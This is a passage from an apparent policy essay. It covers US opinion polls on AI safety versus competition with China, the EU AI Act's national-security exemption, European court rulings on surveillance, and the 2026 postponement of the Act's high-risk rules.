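Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll in October 2026, 64 per cent said so, while 27 per cent said the pace was "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. An Annenberg survey earlier that year, cited by Hendrix, found that 65 per cent of respondents, and 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

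These questions involve no trade-off, but in a few polls people had to choose between caution and staying ahead. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports one conducted within days of Trump's order. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes two by the polling firm Change Research, and TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* covers an earlier one by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution. The table paraphrases the choices.

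| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024 (TIME) | 1,040 Americans | A careful, controlled approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries, or moving as fast as possible to be first | 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose care |
| Change Research, March 2025 (Swartz) | 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules at home, even if American companies become less competitive | A majority chose stricter rules |
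| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% chose care and 20% speed |
| Change Research, April 2026 (Swartz) | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead | A majority chose stricter rules |

The wording probably made people more likely to choose caution. Few people will argue against being careful, and the 2024 question even mentioned terrorists in one of the options. None of the questions described how much of its lead the country would lose or what China might do with it. But the Change Research questions plainly presented losing the lead to China as a drawback of regulation, and in both years more Republicans still favoured regulation than opposed it.

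Voters do care about the competition. In the 2025 Change Research poll, a majority also wanted to preserve the American lead and slow China's progress. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 43 per cent considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22 per cent considered it not too or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54 per cent considered it extremely or very important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats.

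Pew also found that 36 per cent thought China was ahead in AI and only 12 per cent thought the United States was. Most evaluators think the United States is ahead. If voters choose caution even while overestimating China, they probably do not fear China too little, and better information might make them more willing to accept safety rules.

A poll falls short of the consent that Thompson's principle requires, because respondents are not bound by the result and have not heard both sides. It is still evidence against officials' claims that the public would accept fewer safeguards if it understood the race. Elections are better evidence of what people want, but they combine many issues. Lau and colleagues report that in a November 2026 NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate, but this does not show which AI policy they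 wanted.

Voters also disagree on who should write the rules. In the Fox News poll, 28 per cent chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress, which is a tie given the margin of error. Only 11 per cent chose the president.

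## The European Union: national-security exemptions and delayed rules

The European Union passed the first comprehensive law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024. European governments left military and national-security uses out of the act, and in July 2026 the EU postponed many of the remaining rules days before they would have taken effect. Security and competition thus appear to have influenced AI rules there, though one might have expected them to matter less than in the United States. The EU's top court has repeatedly rejected governments' claims that national security puts their surveillance beyond its reach, and no European company builds models as strong as the leading American ones.

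### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and regulates "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or helping the police assess evidence. Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage the risks, check their data, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee the system. Public bodies must usually assess how a high-risk system might affect people's rights before they use it.

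Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors working for an intelligence agency as well as the agency itself. The Act's *Recital 24* justifies it on the grounds that the EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states and that international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force.

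The treaty argument is serious and doesn't depend on competition with China. The EU has no intelligence service of its own, and its members never gave it authority over theirs. A national parliament may also be better placed to question its own country's intelligence agencies. But the exemption doesn't require any country to write its own rules, and a country's agencies have no equivalent of the act's duties until it does.

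Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, expects the exemption to matter less than its wording suggests. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), she argues that a company selling to both police and intelligence agencies would have to build two versions of its product, which may not be profitable. She probably underrates the exemption, because according to the recital, an agency can use a civilian system for national security without being covered by the act. The seller would still have to build the product to the act's standards, but the agency would not have to assess its effect on anyone's rights.

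### Who pressed for it

Reporters from Investigate Europe obtained more than 100 documents from the closed meetings in which the member states' ambassadors negotiated the act. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes the French representative as insisting in November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Sweden and five other countries later supported France. A negotiator for the European Parliament called the battle one of the toughest and said, "we lost it".

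A year later, France raised competition while seeking wider freedom to use surveillance technology. Its delegation warned that companies might otherwise move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role". The argument is weak because the act covers anyone who sells AI in the EU, wherever they are based. A company that moved abroad would escape the rules only for what it sold outside the EU.

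The reporters warn that police could now cite national security to monitor climate protests with AI. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer they interviewed, is critical of government algorithms but says an exemption does not make a practice legal, because constitutions and other laws still protect people. He is right about the law, but Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replies that such protection usually begins only after someone's rights have been violated, and that the people affected are often the least able to complain. The act's main advantage over a lawsuit is that its duties apply before anyone uses the system.

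### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation with 46 member states, adopted its own treaty on AI, human rights and democracy in May 2024. Countries that join do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) says that national-security activities must still comply with international law, and that any interference with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. This guidance does not bind anyone who interprets the treaty.

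An older treaty limits the exemption's effect for European countries. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper by the body that represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, notes that every member must ratify the European Convention on Human Rights. That convention covers national security, and individuals can enforce it in the European Court of Human Rights.

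The United States, Canada, Israel and Japan also helped negotiate the AI treaty, and none of them can be taken to that court. The exemption therefore removes more protection in those countries, where an international court cannot make up for the loss.

### How European courts review security claims

In October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided two cases about data that phone and internet companies hold on who contacts whom, when and from where. *Privacy International* concerned British orders that made companies hand this data to the intelligence agencies in bulk. *La Quadrature du Net* (Joined Cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18) concerned French and Belgian laws that made companies store everyone's data, and a French power to have algorithms search it for signs of terrorism.

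The governments argued that the treaties made national security their own responsibility. The CJEU ruled that EU privacy law applies whenever a state makes companies process people's data, even for national security. Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) conflicts with this case law because it exempts private companies too. She also argues that EU data protection law still covers an exempt AI system if companies originally collected the data.

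The court rejected the British bulk transfers but allowed governments to order general storage or automated analysis for a limited time if they face a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". A court or independent body must be able to review the order and issue a binding decision.

The European Court of Human Rights was more permissive in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), which followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about the British agency GCHQ. GCHQ intercepted huge numbers of messages from international cables and searched them for terms such as email addresses. The court accepted that a state may decide it needs bulk interception, but required safeguards at every stage. British law did not meet this standard because a minister approved the warrants instead of someone independent of the executive. Warrant applications also did not describe the kinds of search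 terms, and analysts could search for a particular person without specific approval.

Both courts apply a test of necessity and proportionality. It consists roughly of five questions:

1. Does a clear and accessible law authorise the measure?
2. Does the measure respond to a real threat to national security?
3. Will it help against that threat?
4. Would something less intrusive work about as well?
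5. Is the benefit large enough to justify the harm to people's rights?

The third and fourth questions are about the competition argument's premises on means and conflict. A government can't answer them just by describing how dangerous its rival is.

### Testing a surveillance programme

Suppose a European country of 10 million adults discovers that a foreign intelligence service is recruiting people to steal designs from its AI and chip companies. Ministers order phone companies to run an AI model over every customer's contacts and movements and to report anyone who behaves like a known recruit. The model detects 90 per cent of agents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Of the 200 agents, 180 are among the 40,000 people with access to the designs. The government could have the model analyse all 10 million adults or only those 40,000.

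| | Whole country | People with access |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 10,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Agents flagged | 180 | 162 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 10,000 | About 40 |
| Share of those flagged who are agents | 2% | 80% |

If parliament has passed a clear law, the programme meets the first condition. It probably also meets the second, because the government has evidence of actual recruitment. A general fear of losing the AI race would not be enough. According to Verfassungsblog, the CJEU distinguishes a serious threat to national security from the "general and permanent risk" of tensions and disturbances. A government therefore cannot use the open-ended competition over AI to justify emergency surveillance indefinitely.

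The programme would help somewhat, but it fails the necessity test. Analysing the whole country would find 18 more agents than the narrower search, but it would also flag almost 10,000 more innocent people, or roughly 550 for each extra agent. Investigators could probably find many of the 18 by following the contacts of the agents they had already caught.

The harm also extends beyond the people flagged, because all 10 million would be under surveillance. The CJEU holds that automated analysis interferes with people's rights whatever the authorities do with the results, and that it may deter people from speaking freely.

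The narrower programme could be lawful with the right safeguards. Under the French ruling, the criteria must be specific and reliable and must not depend solely on sensitive characteristics such as religion. A person must check each match before the authorities act on it. The government must publish general information about the analysis and notify the people it has singled out when doing so would no longer endanger the investigation. These disclosure rules are close to Thompson's principle, since the method is public while the names and exact criteria stay secret.

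Prabu and Wisniak (2026), in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, ask whether rulings about communications data extend to AI systems in general. A case decided after those rulings suggests that some of their reasoning does. In 2022, in a case about screening air passengers against fixed criteria, the CJEU ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria without human intervention. It added that people could not effectively challenge a match that nobody could explain. The ruling covered one directive, but the point about explanation applies to any surveillance model that its operators do not understand.

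The government could avoid the CJEU's stricter rules by having its agency tap the cables itself, without involving the phone companies. EU privacy law would then probably not apply, and the programme would be subject only to national law and the more permissive European Court of Human Rights.

### When governments resist

A ruling also depends on national courts and governments to carry it out. In 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that the threat to France was serious enough to justify general data storage, provided that the government reassessed it regularly. Rojszczak criticises the court for distorting the CJEU's position in *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*. Successive prime ministers then renewed the order each year. An annual review is better than none, but the repeated renewals make the order hard to distinguish from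 a permanent measure.

France has since widened its use of algorithms with a 2024 law that allows an experimental one to look for signs of foreign interference. The parliamentary intelligence committee called such interference an "omnipresent and lasting threat", according to Prabu and Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which campaigned against the exemption. The committee may well be right, but the threat it describes sounds much like the general and permanent risk that the CJEU considers insufficient.

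National courts sometimes reject weak national-security claims. The Spanish government used a program called BOSCO to decide who qualified for help with electricity bills. When the organisation Civio asked for the program's source code in 2018, the government refused, partly on grounds of national security. Spain's Supreme Court did not order it to grant access until 2025. The case shows how far officials may stretch the idea of security and how long it can take to correct them.

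### The Digital Omnibus

The EU postponed other parts of the AI Act for different reasons. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a final version, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply.

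| Rules | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, for instance in hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The legislators delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Starting on time would have made compliance much more expensive. The legislators also tightened the act in one respect, by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

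The regulation mentions competitiveness when it discusses standards, but it does not mention China or an AI race. Competitiveness featured more prominently in the political debate. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, who wrote an influential report on the EU's economic weakness, also called for a delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems.

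Yet the delay hardly affects the most capable models, because the act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and the omnibus did not postpone them. As with the American effort to override state laws, competition helped to justify relaxing rules that have little effect on those models.

More than a hundred civil-society groups opposed the Commission's plans as a retreat from fundamental rights. The EU's data protection authorities supported simpler procedures but worried about how the delay would affect people's rights. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program in 2027 will have fewer protections than the original act promised. The EU's institutions and member states cited missing standards and authorities as their reason for the delay, but they were partly responsible for those gaps.

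The delay will also have some effects after 2027. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is generally exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. A company could therefore launch hiring software in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years. Most software changes often enough to limit this advantage, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if unchanged.

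### Who may delay a law

The Commission originally wanted to decide when the high-risk rules would start. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the rules would have applied six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the dates that are now law. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports that the member states' comments and amendments filled 226 pages by February 2026. The final text replaced the Commission's discretion with fixed dates.

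A delay like this is easier to justify democratically than one an executive imposes alone, because the legislature that made the rules changed them, published its reasons and set an end date. An executive that suspends a law on its own authority overrides the legislators who made it. England's Bill of Rights prohibited this in 1689, after James II had suspended laws without Parliament's consent. The Commission's proposal was less objectionable than such a suspension, because legislators would have granted the power and set a final deadline. President Trump's order against state AI laws did not itself suspend any law, but he issued it after the Senate had refused to block those laws.

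The European procedure still had serious weaknesses. Ministers and legislators settled much of the text in closed meetings, and the approaching deadline made it risky to reject a compromise. The same institutions had also enacted the national-security exemption, which has no expiry date, after negotiations that the public learned about largely from leaks. A vote shows who is responsible for a measure, but citizens also need to know what each of those people argued for to judge them properly. Court review matters too, because even a properly passed law can violate someone's rights.

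### Competing from behind

Europe's weaker position changes the argument from competition. American officials can say that safety rules might endanger their country's lead in frontier models, but Europe has no such lead. In the racing model, a team that cannot win has no reason to cut its precautions. Europe would need far more chips, money and electricity to catch up, and postponing the rules on credit scoring does not provide them.

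Rules can still drive companies away. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI start-ups expected the AI Act to slow innovation in the EU and 16 per cent were considering giving up AI or moving abroad. The start-ups answered before the act was final and had an interest in making it sound costly. Even if their answers were sincere, losing them would be an economic problem, which is a reason to make the rules cheaper to follow but not to exempt intelligence agencies.

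Europe has a stronger argument about dependence. European customers had no say when the American export-control directive of June 2026 cut off two of Anthropic's models. A state that wants to protect its citizens from foreign domination has good reason to build its own computing capacity and support its own developers. Europe also has some influence over models it cannot build, because American companies that want to sell them in the EU must follow the act's rules for general-purpose models. It would lose some of that influence if it weakened those rules to catch up.
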